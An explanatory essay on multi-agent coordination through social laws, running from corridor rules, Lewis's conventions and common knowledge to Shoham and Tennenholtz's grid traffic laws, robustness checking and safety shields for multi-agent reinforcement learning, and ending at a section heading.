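# Coordinating autonomous agents through shared rules instead of a shared world model

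## What agents must share in order to act safely together

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting several independent agents (robots, vehicles, programs, people) to act in one environment without getting in each other's way. Suppose two delivery robots from different makers meet head-on in a hospital corridor. They can exchange maps and routes by radio, combine them, and compute who goes where. Alternatively, each can keep its map to itself and move to its own right. Both methods get the robots past each other, but the second requires them to share much less. Computer scientists and philosophers have long asked how much safety agents can get from the second method.

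Each robot carries a *world model*, a representation of the state of its environment and of how actions change it. This includes where the walls and the other robot are, and what happens when the wheels turn. *Pooling* means combining the agents' beliefs into one common world model before they act. A *joint action* is the combination of actions that all agents take at one moment. In the formal model in Moses and Tennenholtz's *Artificial Social Systems*, each agent's next state depends on the joint action, so whether a swerve to the right is safe depends on what the other robot does. "Keep right" is a *norm*, a rule shared by a group that says which actions are permitted, required or forbidden in which situations. A norm is a *social law* if a designer fixes it in advance and assumes that all agents obey it. A robot's *permitted set* is the set of actions that the rules allow it in its present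 situation. *Compliance* is the extent to which the robots obey the rules. A robot with faulty steering, for example, may have the rule in memory and still drift left.

### Pooling, its gains and its costs

The simplest way for agents to pool what they know is a blackboard, a shared memory where every agent writes its findings and reads the others'. These findings soon contradict each other. One robot's map shows the fire door open while the other's shows it shut, and a planner cannot use both. Belief merging settles such conflicts, for instance by trusting the newer reading, counting votes among many robots, or weighing probabilities.

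The agents then need a plan, and the usual mathematical tool for finding one is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An agent does not see the true state of the world, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, called its belief. It looks for a policy, a mapping from beliefs to actions, that earns the most reward over time. Teams can use a decentralised version, in which each agent acts on its own history of actions and observations, or a pooled version, the multiagent POMDP, in which every agent receives everyone's observations. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) states that the pooled version assumes communication without noise, delay or penalty. Under that assumption, the team's problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP with one central controller that takes in joint observations and issues joint actions.

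This reduction is valuable because planning for agents with separate observations is very hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with only a few agents. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and they most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Roughly, each agent has to plan for everything the others might have seen. For this reason, *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) starts from policies for the problem in which agents pool their observations, and leaves the decentralised problem unsolved. Much of the difficulty comes from interaction between agents. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers teams whose observations together reveal the full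 state. If no agent's actions affect what another observes or how another's part of the world changes, planning for these teams is NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. A rule that keeps agents out of each other's way would probably move a system towards this easier case. The hardness results also concern finding the best joint plan, which "keep right" is not meant to be.

Pooling information also lets an agent learn about things its own sensors can't detect. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that warns the cars behind it of debris on the road, which is information no lane rule supplies. They also ask how to share video feeds from many smart vehicles while pricing them fairly and protecting privacy. Privacy is also a concern in the hospital, where a robot's route and cargo reveal a good deal about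 patients and customers.

The other drawbacks grow with the size of the team. With five moves each, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten robots have 9,765,625, and the number of joint observations grows in the same way. Moses and Tennenholtz add that central control makes the whole system depend on the reliability of the central element and the lines leading to it.

Sharing a map also spreads errors that would mislead only one robot if each kept its own. Suppose a robot's camera is right four times in five and reports that the fire door is open. If the robot started at even odds, it should now put the odds that the door is open at 4 to 1. It passes this belief to a second robot, which sends it back as its own. If the first robot treats the message as an independent reading, it raises the odds to 16 to 1, a confidence of about 94 per cent, on the evidence of a single camera. Both robots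 then plan a route through a door that may be shut. A merging procedure can guard against this by recording where each reading came from, but the robots must then send more data.

Agents that pool only some of their information can choose conflicting actions, a problem addressed in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025). The paper's agents start from the same prior belief, but limited communication leaves them with different histories. For example, one robot may know about a spill and compute that both should pass on the left, while the other does not know and computes that both should pass on the right. If each carried out its part of its own plan, they would then collide, although they would have avoided each other by following the same plan.

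### The product condition

In the corridor, each robot's "right" is the right-hand side in its own direction of travel. The robots pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. If one keeps right and the other left, they head for the same wall and collide. So of the four joint actions, only (right, right) and (left, left) are safe.

Now let a rule give each agent *i* a permitted set *R*ᵢ, and let *S* be the set of safe joint actions. The rule guarantees safety if every combination of individually permitted actions is safe:

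$$R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n \subseteq S$$

This is the *product condition*. The left side is a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations with one action from each agent's permitted set. For two agents, it can be drawn as a rectangle. "Keep right" satisfies the condition because its only combination is (right, right). A rule that lets both robots use either side fails because the rectangle then includes the two combinations in which the robots collide. It fails even though each robot has a safe choice available and either side would be safe if the other robot matched it.

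If each agent picks an action from its own permitted set, the joint action lies in the product of those sets, and therefore in *S*. This proves the guarantee without using the agents' maps, forecasts or reasons, so the agents can keep those private.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Permitted sets change with the situation, so the inclusion has to hold in every situation the agents can reach, and each agent's set may depend only on what that agent can detect. The definition of "safe" has to account for what happens next, because a robot that enters the corridor too fast to stop may have no permitted action a second later, even if it hasn't hit anyone yet. Every agent also has to comply. If one robot acts outside its permitted set, the joint action may lie outside the product, and the guarantee no longer holds for any of them.

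The condition also rules out some safe behavior. A robot delivering a parcel to a door on its left would do better if both robots passed on the left, which would be safe. But no pair of permitted sets can allow both (left, left) and (right, right) without also allowing the combinations that cause collisions. A fixed rule must therefore exclude one of the two safe combinations, while robots that pool their knowledge can choose the better one each time.

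The condition also doesn't ensure that anything gets done, since a rule that made every robot stand still would satisfy it. Moses and Tennenholtz address this in what they call the golden mean problem, which is to find a restricted set of strategies such that, for every accepted goal, an agent has a permitted strategy that earns at least a given payoff against *every* combination of the others' permitted strategies. A restriction removes options from one agent but can give others plans they did not have. If an agent waiting at an intersection may drive in at any moment, no other agent can have a plan that guarantees a safe crossing, but forbidding the first agent to do so makes such a plan possible. Designers of traffic laws for robots on a grid have to balance these effects by hand, while some learning systems compute the permitted sets by algorithm.

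### What stays in common when beliefs do not

Agents with private world models must still share the rule and the meaning of its words. Suppose two robots are told to keep right, but one maker takes "right" to mean the right-hand side in the direction of travel and the other takes it to mean the east wall on the floor plan. When the second maker's robot heads south, it will collide with the first maker's robot heading north, because both keep to the east wall. The same ambiguity can arise without a written rule, as in a case from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Yesterday I telephoned you, the line failed, and I called back. Today you telephone me and the line fails again. Yesterday's success fits both "the same person calls back as last time" and "the original caller calls back", but today the first means I should call and the second means you should.

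Writing the rule down removes this kind of ambiguity only as far as the wording is exact. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) raises this point about agents built on language models. These agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is flexible but prone to ambiguity, and which needs grounding, a reliable tie between words and what they refer to. Older agent systems used formal languages partly to avoid such misreadings.

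The agents must also be able to tell when the rule applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a pedestrian who causes a small traffic jam by crossing against a red light. She knew the rule but had not noticed the signal, which all the motorists had seen. Agents that share a rule must therefore still agree on the facts that determine whether it applies, such as whether they are in a corridor, whether something is coming, or whether the light is red. They may disagree about everything else. This can require them to share far less than full pooling would, provided that the rule's conditions are ones every agent's sensors can check.

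### Why the rule has to come first

Without a rule, the robots must settle on a side when they meet. Each should go right only if it expects the other to go right, which the other will do only if it expects the same of the first, and so on. Lewis calls this a coordination problem, a situation in which several combinations of actions would suit everyone and each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. One of his examples is a winding two-lane road where no driver cares which side he uses, as long as the others use the same one.

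David Lewis defines a convention as a self-sustaining solution to a coordination problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity in a recurrent situation is a convention in a population if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must be an alternative regularity, such as driving on the left, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it. All of this must be common knowledge in the population.

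The preference for conformity explains why "keep right" needs little enforcement, since no robot gains by swerving left into an oncoming one. Where an agent gains by breaking a rule that the others keep, as in the prisoner's dilemma, Lewis's mechanism does not secure compliance, which then requires sanctions or a design that prevents violations. Critics have disputed almost every part of Lewis's definition, including the requirement of common knowledge. Margaret Gilbert objects that people could follow a Lewisian convention without regarding it as a norm, though this matters less for robots whose makers build the norm in.

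Expectations can come from explicit agreement, which Lewis counts as especially effective, but people also coordinate on whatever option stands out or on what worked before. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show why agreeing on the spot is difficult even for machines with radios.

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The central example is the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. General A sends "attack at dawn". He cannot count on General B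 until he hears that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B cannot count on A until B hears that the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivery adds only one level of knowledge, and the generals need every level, so no finite number of messages is enough.

No protocol can avoid this problem, and the proof is short. Suppose that *k* + 1 delivered messages were enough to guarantee a joint attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it were lost. A correct protocol never lets one general attack alone, so the other must also attack, whether or not he receives that message. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and *k* were enough. Repeating this step removes every message, and the generals would have to attack even though B has never heard of the plan. So if the messenger is unreliable, a protocol that never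 lets one division attack alone can never let either attack at all.

Even when delivery is reliable, uncertain timing can prevent agents from gaining common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, with no time stamp. The sender must wait ε seconds before it knows that the receiver has the message. The receiver cannot tell whether its copy was late, so it must allow for that wait, and each further round of "she knows that he knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so the agents never reach it. A shared memory would avoid this problem, but two robots linked by radio do not have one. Halpern and Moses note that if processors share one memory and base their knowledge on its contents, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge.

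The robots can avoid the generals' problem because, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out, it assumes that the generals have no initial plans for attack. Halpern and Moses prove that, where messages may fail, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would also have been common knowledge with no messages at all. The theorem doesn't rule out common knowledge that the agents have from the start. Halpern and Moses compare information that designers put into processors before adding them to a system with the meaning of a red light among licensed drivers. If both makers have installed "keep right" in every robot, the robots can pass each other without radio contact.

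Safety under the product condition does not strictly need common knowledge. The generals hold back because each will attack only if the other does, whereas a robot built to keep right does so whatever it believes about the machine ahead. Common knowledge is still useful because it lets a robot count on the other's compliance and pass at normal speed. Without that assurance, it should move very slowly.

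Changing a shared rule brings back the two generals' problem. If a fleet is told by radio to switch from keeping right to keeping left, some robots will for a while follow the old rule while others follow the new one. If all the robots share a clock and every message arrives within a known time, the makers can schedule the change for after the last message must have arrived. If messages can be lost, no exchange of messages can make the new rule common knowledge.

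Negotiating on the spot can still be useful. According to Halpern and Moses, only strictly simultaneous, guaranteed coordination needs common knowledge. Under suitable assumptions about message delivery, a protocol can ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably does too. That may be good enough for two robots in a corridor, particularly if both stop when the exchange breaks down.

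A standing rule alone does not let agents coordinate a response to something only one of them has seen. With a standing order to attack at the first dawn after the new moon, the generals need no messenger. But if only A sees enemy reinforcements arrive that night, both divisions will still march into the valley under that order. They would have been safe holding back together or attacking together on a better day, but they cannot choose between these options based on what A saw unless B receives some word of it.

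## Robots on a grid that obey traffic laws

Traffic rules are harder to design when many robots cross each other's paths, as in a warehouse whose aisles form a grid. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) put *m* robots on an *n*-by-*n* grid. Each robot receives destinations at unpredictable times and must reach them without hitting the others. The robots don't negotiate or report to a controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked whether a social law could get every robot to its destinations, and how much longer the trips would take.

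The motivating case was a building that Stanford was planning, with about 100 mobile robots. Members of the department would program the robots individually, as they did with workstations. A single programmer for the whole fleet would have had to foresee every interaction and revise all the programs whenever a robot joined or left. Robots without rules could negotiate each conflict, but they might have to do so at every step.

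In each time step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except that the first move after a stop takes *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1. The robots share a clock and a numbering of rows and columns, but not their destinations, routes or reasons.

### One circuit for every robot

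Traffic Law 1 suits robots that cannot sense each other. Every robot must keep moving along the same fixed circuit through all the cells. The circuit snakes down the grid, left along even rows and right along odd ones, and returns to the top along the rightmost column. Each robot moves one cell per step, so the distance between any two of them along the circuit never changes, and robots that start in different cells never meet.

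This law meets the product condition in the simplest possible way, because each permitted set contains a single action. To obey it, a robot only has to know which cell it is in. But the robot has no choice of action, and some trips are very long. If *n* = 100, the circuit has 10,000 cells, and a robot headed for the cell just behind it must drive 9,999 steps. In general, a trip takes O(*n*²) steps, meaning at most some constant times *n*².

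### One-way lanes and priority at junctions

Traffic Law 2 assumes that a robot can detect others in neighboring cells. It also requires that the number of robots grow no faster than the square root of *n*, which suggests a limit of about ten robots for *n* = 100.

The designer lays a coarser grid of lanes over the original one, dividing it into blocks of 2*m* × 2*m* cells. With ten robots, each block measures 20 by 20. The lanes are one-way, and neighbouring lanes run in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. On each journey, a robot may turn between rows and columns at most *k* times, where *k* is a small constant. These arrangements ensure that the robot waits at most *k* times per journey for any one other robot.

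Destinations lie inside the blocks, where robots need access to every cell and one-way lanes would not be enough. A robot enters a block along its lowest row and heads for a fixed starting cell, *x*. When it reaches *x*, or finds another robot in front of it on the way, it stops and waits for 2*n* + *ckm* steps. This gives any robot still on the road roughly enough time to cross the whole grid (2*n*), including all its stops and restarts (*ckm*). The robot must then travel from *x* to a fixed cell *g* in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps and leave the block by a fixed path.

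The shortest route from *x* to *g* takes 4*m* − 2 steps, so a robot that takes exactly that many steps gets one cell closer to *g* each time it moves. Two robots that left *x* at different times are therefore always at different distances from *g*, so they cannot be in the same cell. This holds whichever of the many shortest routes each robot chooses, so neither has to tell the other its route.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law prevents all collisions and that a robot following it can finish a trip in *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*) steps if the trip would take *t* steps on an empty grid. The o(*n*) term becomes negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows.

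### The laws on a grid of 100 by 100

For *n* = 100 and *t* = 100, the leading terms of that formula give 300 steps, but the lower-order terms still matter on a grid of this size. If *c* = 2 and *k* = 3, ten robots add 60 steps to the wait inside the block, and the route from *x* to *g* takes 38. One-way lanes also force some detours. A realistic total is therefore around 400 steps, far below the 9,999 that Traffic Law 1 may require.

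Another way to use the robots' sensors would be to let only one robot move in each time step, and only into a free cell. With ten robots, a trip of 100 moves would then take about 1,000 time steps, and robots could still block one another.

Most of the delay under Traffic Law 2 comes from the long wait. The robot can switch off its engine while it waits, so on long trips it uses hardly more energy than it would alone. If robots restart quickly, the designer can drop the wait. With *c* = 1.5, a long trip then takes about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate efficiently may be more useful than building a sophisticated communication scheme.

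Traffic Law 5 applies the distance argument to the whole grid. Robots travel from a cell near the bottom right corner to the top left corner by any shortest route that stays out of the top row, then return along the top row and the rightmost column. With fewer than *n* robots, the law guarantees that each can reach any destination within 4*n* steps, without sensing or stopping.

| Law | What a robot must detect | Steps for a trip of 100 (*n* = 100, about 10 robots) | What a robot can choose |
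|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1 | Its own cell | Up to 9,999 | Nothing |
| Traffic Law 2 | Its own cell and the robots next to it | 300 plus lower-order terms, or about 400 | Its route along the lanes and inside blocks |
| Traffic Law 5 | Its own cell | Up to 400 | Its route from the bottom right to the top left |

At this size, Traffic Law 5 does about as well as Traffic Law 2 while using simpler robots. But under Traffic Law 5, a robot with several errands has to complete the loop and start again unless the errands all lie on one route towards the top left corner.

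Pooling information would be faster than any of these laws. No plan can beat 100 steps, and with ten robots on 10,000 cells, a central planner that knew every destination could probably keep the trips close to that. Trips under Traffic Law 2 therefore take three or four times as long as they would with a planner, but the robots never have to disclose a destination or depend on a controller.

### Why finding a useful law is hard

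Shoham and Tennenholtz also define a social law in general terms, as a set of pairs (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ is the condition under which the law forbids it. For example, *a* might be "turn left" and φ might be "a car is approaching from the opposite direction".

Such a law can help an agent predict the results of its actions. A driver who knows the traffic law can rule out a crash on a left turn without knowing the other drivers' plans. In the formal model, each action in each state has a set of possible next states, and a stricter law can shrink that set but never enlarge it.

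A stricter law leaves agents fewer actions but makes those actions more predictable. To balance the two, the designer names *focal states*, the states that agents will want to travel between, such as loading bays. A law is *useful* if an agent has a legal plan for getting from any focal state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. They prove this by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a problem about laws. In 3-SAT, the solver is given a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*" and must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

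In the translation, each clause becomes a state, and the agent has to get from the first state to the last. In the state for "*x* or *y* or not *z*", it can try the actions *x*, *y* and not-*z*. The action *x* moves it forward only if the law forbids not-*x*, and the other actions follow the same rule. A useful law must therefore make at least one action work for each clause. It cannot make both *x* and not-*x* work, since each works only if the other is forbidden. The actions that work give a consistent assignment that makes every clause true. Anyone who could quickly find useful laws could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

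This is much milder than the difficulty of optimal joint planning for agents with separate observations. A designer also has to find the law only once, before the robots start work, and can use insight instead of searching. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that people can see the value of keeping right without simulating anyone's route. They also show that, if each state has few possible transitions, the problem can be solved in polynomial time under three conditions: the number of focal states is fixed, the plans between them are short, and those plans always pass through the same sequence of states. If any of the three conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again.

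Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law. They leave open how much damage rogue agents could do, and whether agents could arrive at a law by trial and error without a designer.

### How much a law has to forbid

Several useful laws may exist for the same system, and some forbid more than they need to. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law *minimal* if no other useful law forbids strictly less. Their main example is an assembly line with stations in a ring. Each robot can move one station forward (clockwise) or back, or stay where it is, and can see whether the two stations on either side of it are free.

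A law that makes every robot move forward all the time prevents collisions and lets each robot reach every station. But a robot that needs to reach the station just behind it has to go almost all the way round. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz replace this law with two prohibitions. A robot may always move forward, but it may not stay put if another robot is directly behind it, and it may move back only if the two stations behind it are free.

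This is safe because each robot yields to the robot behind it. If one robot is directly behind another, the one in front has to move on, so the one behind can take its place. If one empty station separates them, the one in front may stay but cannot back up, so only the one behind can enter the gap. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that the law is minimal, meaning that permitting any further action would require a new prohibition elsewhere.

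The relaxed law gives robots more options but no new guarantees. A robot may pause to load if no robot is behind it, but it has to leave as soon as another comes up. As before, it can always count only on being able to move forward. Compliance also depends more on the robots' sensors, because a robot that stays where it is, wrongly believing that the station behind it is free, breaks the law without knowing it. A robot with no sensors can still comply by always moving forward, even among robots that use the extra freedom.

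Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose simplicity as a second criterion. A law is simpler if it requires an agent to distinguish fewer kinds of situation. In their analogy, a rule that allows overtaking on a two-lane road when the opposite lane is clear works only if drivers can see oncoming cars, so a ban may be better at night. No law for the ring is both minimal and simple in their sense, but a variant of Traffic Law 5 is both on the square grid. It lets robots choose between up and left in the interior, prescribes one direction elsewhere, and doesn't require robots to detect each other.

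Relaxing a law step by step is also hard in general. It is NP-hard to decide whether a useful law would stay useful if it no longer forbade a particular action in a particular state.

### Checking a law by searching for a failure

Designers make mistakes with even small sets of rules, so they need a way to test them. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, built a test from ordinary planning software. STRIPS is a planning language in which a state is a list of facts, and an action is defined by the facts it requires (its preconditions), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A law can add or remove actions or change their preconditions. It can also mark a precondition, such as a green light, as one to wait for, so that the agent holds still until it is true instead of failing.

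Karpas and colleagues call a law *rationally robust* if each agent can choose any plan that would work if it were alone, and all the agents will still reach their goals, whatever order their actions happen in. A stricter version, adversarial robustness, protects an agent even if all the others use their legal actions only to obstruct it.

To test for rational robustness, the program gives each agent a private copy of the world and adds one shared copy. Every action takes effect in both the agent's private copy and the shared one. The program then uses a planner to look for a set of plans that all succeed in the private copies but lead to a failed action or a deadlock in the shared one. In a deadlock, every unfinished agent is waiting for something that will never happen. Finding such a set gives the designer a concrete counterexample, while proving that none exists shows that the law is robust.

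Karpas and colleagues used this method to design a law for a crossing where cars arrive from four sides and drive straight on. When there was no law, the planner found a crash. They then required cars to wait until the space ahead was clear, and the planner found a deadlock. They also required cars to yield to cars from the right, and the planner found another deadlock, in which a car at each entrance waited for the car to its right. In the final version, only cars from the north and south have to yield, and no car may enter the crossing when its way is blocked. The planner confirmed that this law is robust, and every run took a fraction of a second.

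The method also handled 63 of 66 standard planning problems within a five-minute limit, most of them in under a second. But nobody had designed robust laws for these problems, so the planner probably had to find a failure in most of them. Proving that a large system has no failure may take much longer.

A designer can also automate the search for a law. In *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020) test possible laws with the verification method and use information from the failed tests to guide the search.

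### When moves can fail

In the models so far, a robot that decides to turn left always turns left. Real wheels slip, so a law may make collisions rare but not impossible. In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much of its expected reward an agent keeps when it plans as if it were alone.

Fernandez and colleagues describe the world as a stochastic game. In each state, all agents choose actions at once, and the joint action determines their rewards and the probabilities of the next states. Each agent also has a default policy, usually to do nothing. If all agents except agent *i* follow their defaults, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent planning problem, which they call agent *i*'s *single-agent projection*. With five moves per robot, agent *i* then has to compare only five actions in each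 state, however many other robots there are.

Let *E*ᵢ be the expected reward that agent *i* earns with the best policy for its projection. Fernandez and colleagues call *E*ᵢ the *guaranteed utility*, though they note that it is only a benchmark because other agents may well get in the way. A system is *α-robust* if every agent earns at least α*E*ᵢ when each follows an optimal policy for its own projection. An α of 0.9 means that no agent loses more than a tenth of its benchmark by ignoring the others when it plans.

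Agents often have several optimal policies, such as two equally short routes, and the guarantee has to hold for every combination of them. The method for finding the highest possible α starts by solving each agent's projection and listing *A*ᵢ\*(*s*), the set of all actions that are optimal for agent *i* in state *s*. It then builds a *worst-case decision process* for each agent. In this process, a single imaginary controller picks everyone's actions so as to make agent *i*'s reward as low as possible, but it may choose only from

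$$A_1^*(s) \times A_2^*(s) \times \dots \times A_n^*(s)$$

If *F*ᵢ is the expected reward that agent *i* still earns in this process, the highest level of robustness is

$$\alpha^* = \min_i \frac{F_i}{E_i}$$

No higher level is possible, because the controller has found optimal policies that leave some agent with exactly this share. No combination of optimal policies can leave an agent with less, because the controller could have chosen that combination too.

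The set of joint actions is a Cartesian product, as in the product condition. But the product condition allows an agent to take any permitted action, even a poor one, while here the other agents must both obey the law and plan optimally. A robot that takes a legal but pointless detour could cause a collision that was not included in the calculation. Fernandez and colleagues suggest widening the sets to include nearly optimal actions, which would cover small errors of this kind.

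The simplest example is a two-by-two grid. The blue agent starts in the northwest and earns a reward of 1 in the southeast, while the red agent starts in the southeast and earns 1 in the northwest. If they enter the same cell, both are stuck there with no reward. On an otherwise empty grid, each agent could go through the northeast or the southwest and earn 1 either way, so *E* = 1 for both. In the worst case, both choose the northeast and collide there, so *F* = 0. Neither planning alone nor planning against the worst case guarantees either agent any reward.

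Suppose a law allows only clockwise moves. Blue has to go through the northeast and red through the southwest. Each has only one possible route, the two routes never meet, and *F* = *E* = 1, so α\* = 1. Allowing only counterclockwise moves would work just as well, but as with keeping left or right in the corridor, the law must specify one direction.

The example depends on the default policy. If red stood still in the southeast by default, it would occupy blue's destination, and blue's projection would be worth nothing. In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by starting the agents outside the grid. Each has to "drop in" before it can move, so an agent that does nothing stays off the grid.

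### Longer grids and a speed limit

The experiments use grids of two rows and varying length. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 100, and a move may fail and take the agent to a different neighbouring cell. Because the agents now accumulate penalties instead of rewards, *F*ᵢ/*E*ᵢ rises above 1 when interference makes an agent worse off, so the ratio must be inverted for losses to show as values below 1.

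When moves never fail, agents that drive along separate rows have α = 1, whether they travel in the same direction or in opposite ones. Agents that have to swap corners do badly because each must change rows somewhere, every place to do so is equally good for an agent on its own, and some combinations of choices end in a collision. A law that makes them move clockwise and change rows as late as possible raises α to 1. When moves can fail, α does not reach 1 in any scenario.

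In another version, agents choose between fast moves, which cost 1 but may slip, and slow moves, which cost 2 and always succeed. A law that bans fast moves prevents slipping but raises the cost of every trip. The product α*E*ᵢ is what matters to an agent, because a law can raise α while lowering *E*ᵢ. Suppose a strict speed limit let cars keep 95 per cent of a benchmark of 40, while a looser rule let them keep 60 per cent of a benchmark of 100. The looser rule would guarantee them 60 and the strict limit only 38, even though the strict limit is more robust.

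The results for the speed limit were mixed:

- If fast moves never slip, the limit brings no benefit.
- When fast moves succeed 60 or 80 per cent of the time, the limit makes no difference to agents in parallel lanes, and it helps agents travelling in opposite directions.
- For agents that swap corners under the clockwise law, the limit helps on small grids and hurts on large ones. A likely reason is that slow moves cost extra in every cell, while a collision costs 100 once.
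- For agents that swap corners without the clockwise law, it only adds to the cost. Their problem is that their routes conflict, and driving more slowly along conflicting routes does not help.

Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a better law might make agents slow down only when another agent is nearby. Agents would then need to sense each other, which a general speed limit does not require.

### The designer still needs a common model

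These laws let robots act without a common world model, but the designer needs a model of the world to show that a law works. For Traffic Law 2, the designer has to know the size of the grid, the range of the robots' sensors and how long a robot takes to restart. The designer also needs to know how many robots there will be, because the block size and the waiting time both depend on that number, *m*. Robots can come and go without anyone reprogramming the others, as long as there are never more than the designer allowed for.

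The automated methods need even more information. The software of Karpas and colleagues takes as input a single description of the world, including every agent's actions and goals. Fernandez and colleagues assume that whoever verifies the law knows the probabilities of all outcomes and every agent's optimal value function, at least approximately. The verifier also has to consider joint actions, which the agents no longer have to do. Someone therefore pools the information once at design time, instead of the agents pooling it at run time, and does so on a computer that isn't also steering a robot.

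Verifying a law this way also affects privacy, because a hospital would need each robot maker to disclose its machines' goals. Karpas and colleagues note that a list of possible goals would be enough. Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws require no disclosure, because their proofs cover every destination a robot could have.

The guarantee also determines how good each robot's private model must be. Under Traffic Law 1, a robot needs only its own position. Under α-robustness, each agent must choose optimal actions for its own projection, so it needs a correct model of what its moves do. In the formal model, it also sees the full state of the world, including the other agents' positions, and can ignore only their goals and plans. In *The Coordination of Multiple Agents with Social Law*, a 2018 student project, Wu, Schlakman and Eljarrat had two physical robots clean a floor of 12 squares under a social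 law. The robots did not communicate with each other, but they used a map that a robot had made beforehand by scanning the room.

A model made in advance can become outdated. If a shelf falls across the circuit of Traffic Law 1, the next robot has no legal move that avoids it and cannot see it. Robots that pooled their knowledge could warn each other and choose new routes, but robots under the fixed law have to wait for a new law.

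Agents that learn cause a similar problem, because they change the system the designer checked. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) argues that a designer may not be able to anticipate every law these agents will need. A minimal law leaves them more room to adapt, but it does not cover an agent that gains or loses an action. The paper starts with designed laws and verifies them again after the agents learn something, so the check must be fast enough to repeat each time.

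## Learning agents with separate lists of permitted moves

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed their traffic laws by hand, for programmers to build into robots. Many newer agents choose moves through *reinforcement learning* instead of a hand-written program. An agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. It learns that collisions are bad by colliding, which is expensive in a warehouse, though harmless in a simulator. A penalty for collisions doesn't solve the problem. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) points out that the right penalty for a crash between driverless cars would be infinite, which is impractical for a learning algorithm, and that a car would still have to crash to receive it.

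A *shield* is a filter that removes unsafe actions from an agent's choices before it acts. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, then checks the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Either kind works from the first step of training, when the agent still acts more or less at random. The agent can be a neural network that nobody understands, because safety depends only on the shield. Since an agent can't break a rule that its shield enforces, shields also remove much of the compliance problem that Shoham and Tennenholtz left open.

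### One shield for all the agents

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shields from one learning agent to several. In the simpler of their two designs, a single central shield receives the joint action that the agents propose and corrects it if necessary. Their example has a blue and an orange agent in a row of cells. Each can move left, move right or stay. When blue is directly to the left of orange, three of the nine joint actions make them collide:

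| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | safe | safe | safe |
| Blue stays | collision | safe | safe |
| Blue moves right | collision | collision | safe |

If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, the shield makes both stay and gives orange a small penalty to learn from. The shield never changes a safe joint action, and it corrects an unsafe one by changing as few agents' moves as possible.

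Software computes the shield by treating safety as a game in which the environment presents a situation and the agents respond with a joint action. It finds the states from which the agents can always avoid a collision, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only joint actions that stay within those states. This requires only a coarse model of the environment. Here, the distance between the agents is enough, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough for a team of rescue robots. The calculation does not use the agents' rewards or what they have learned about the terrain.

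A central shield lets agents keep separate beliefs, but every agent has to report its intended move and wait for an answer at each step. The computation needed to construct the shield also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Splitting the shield

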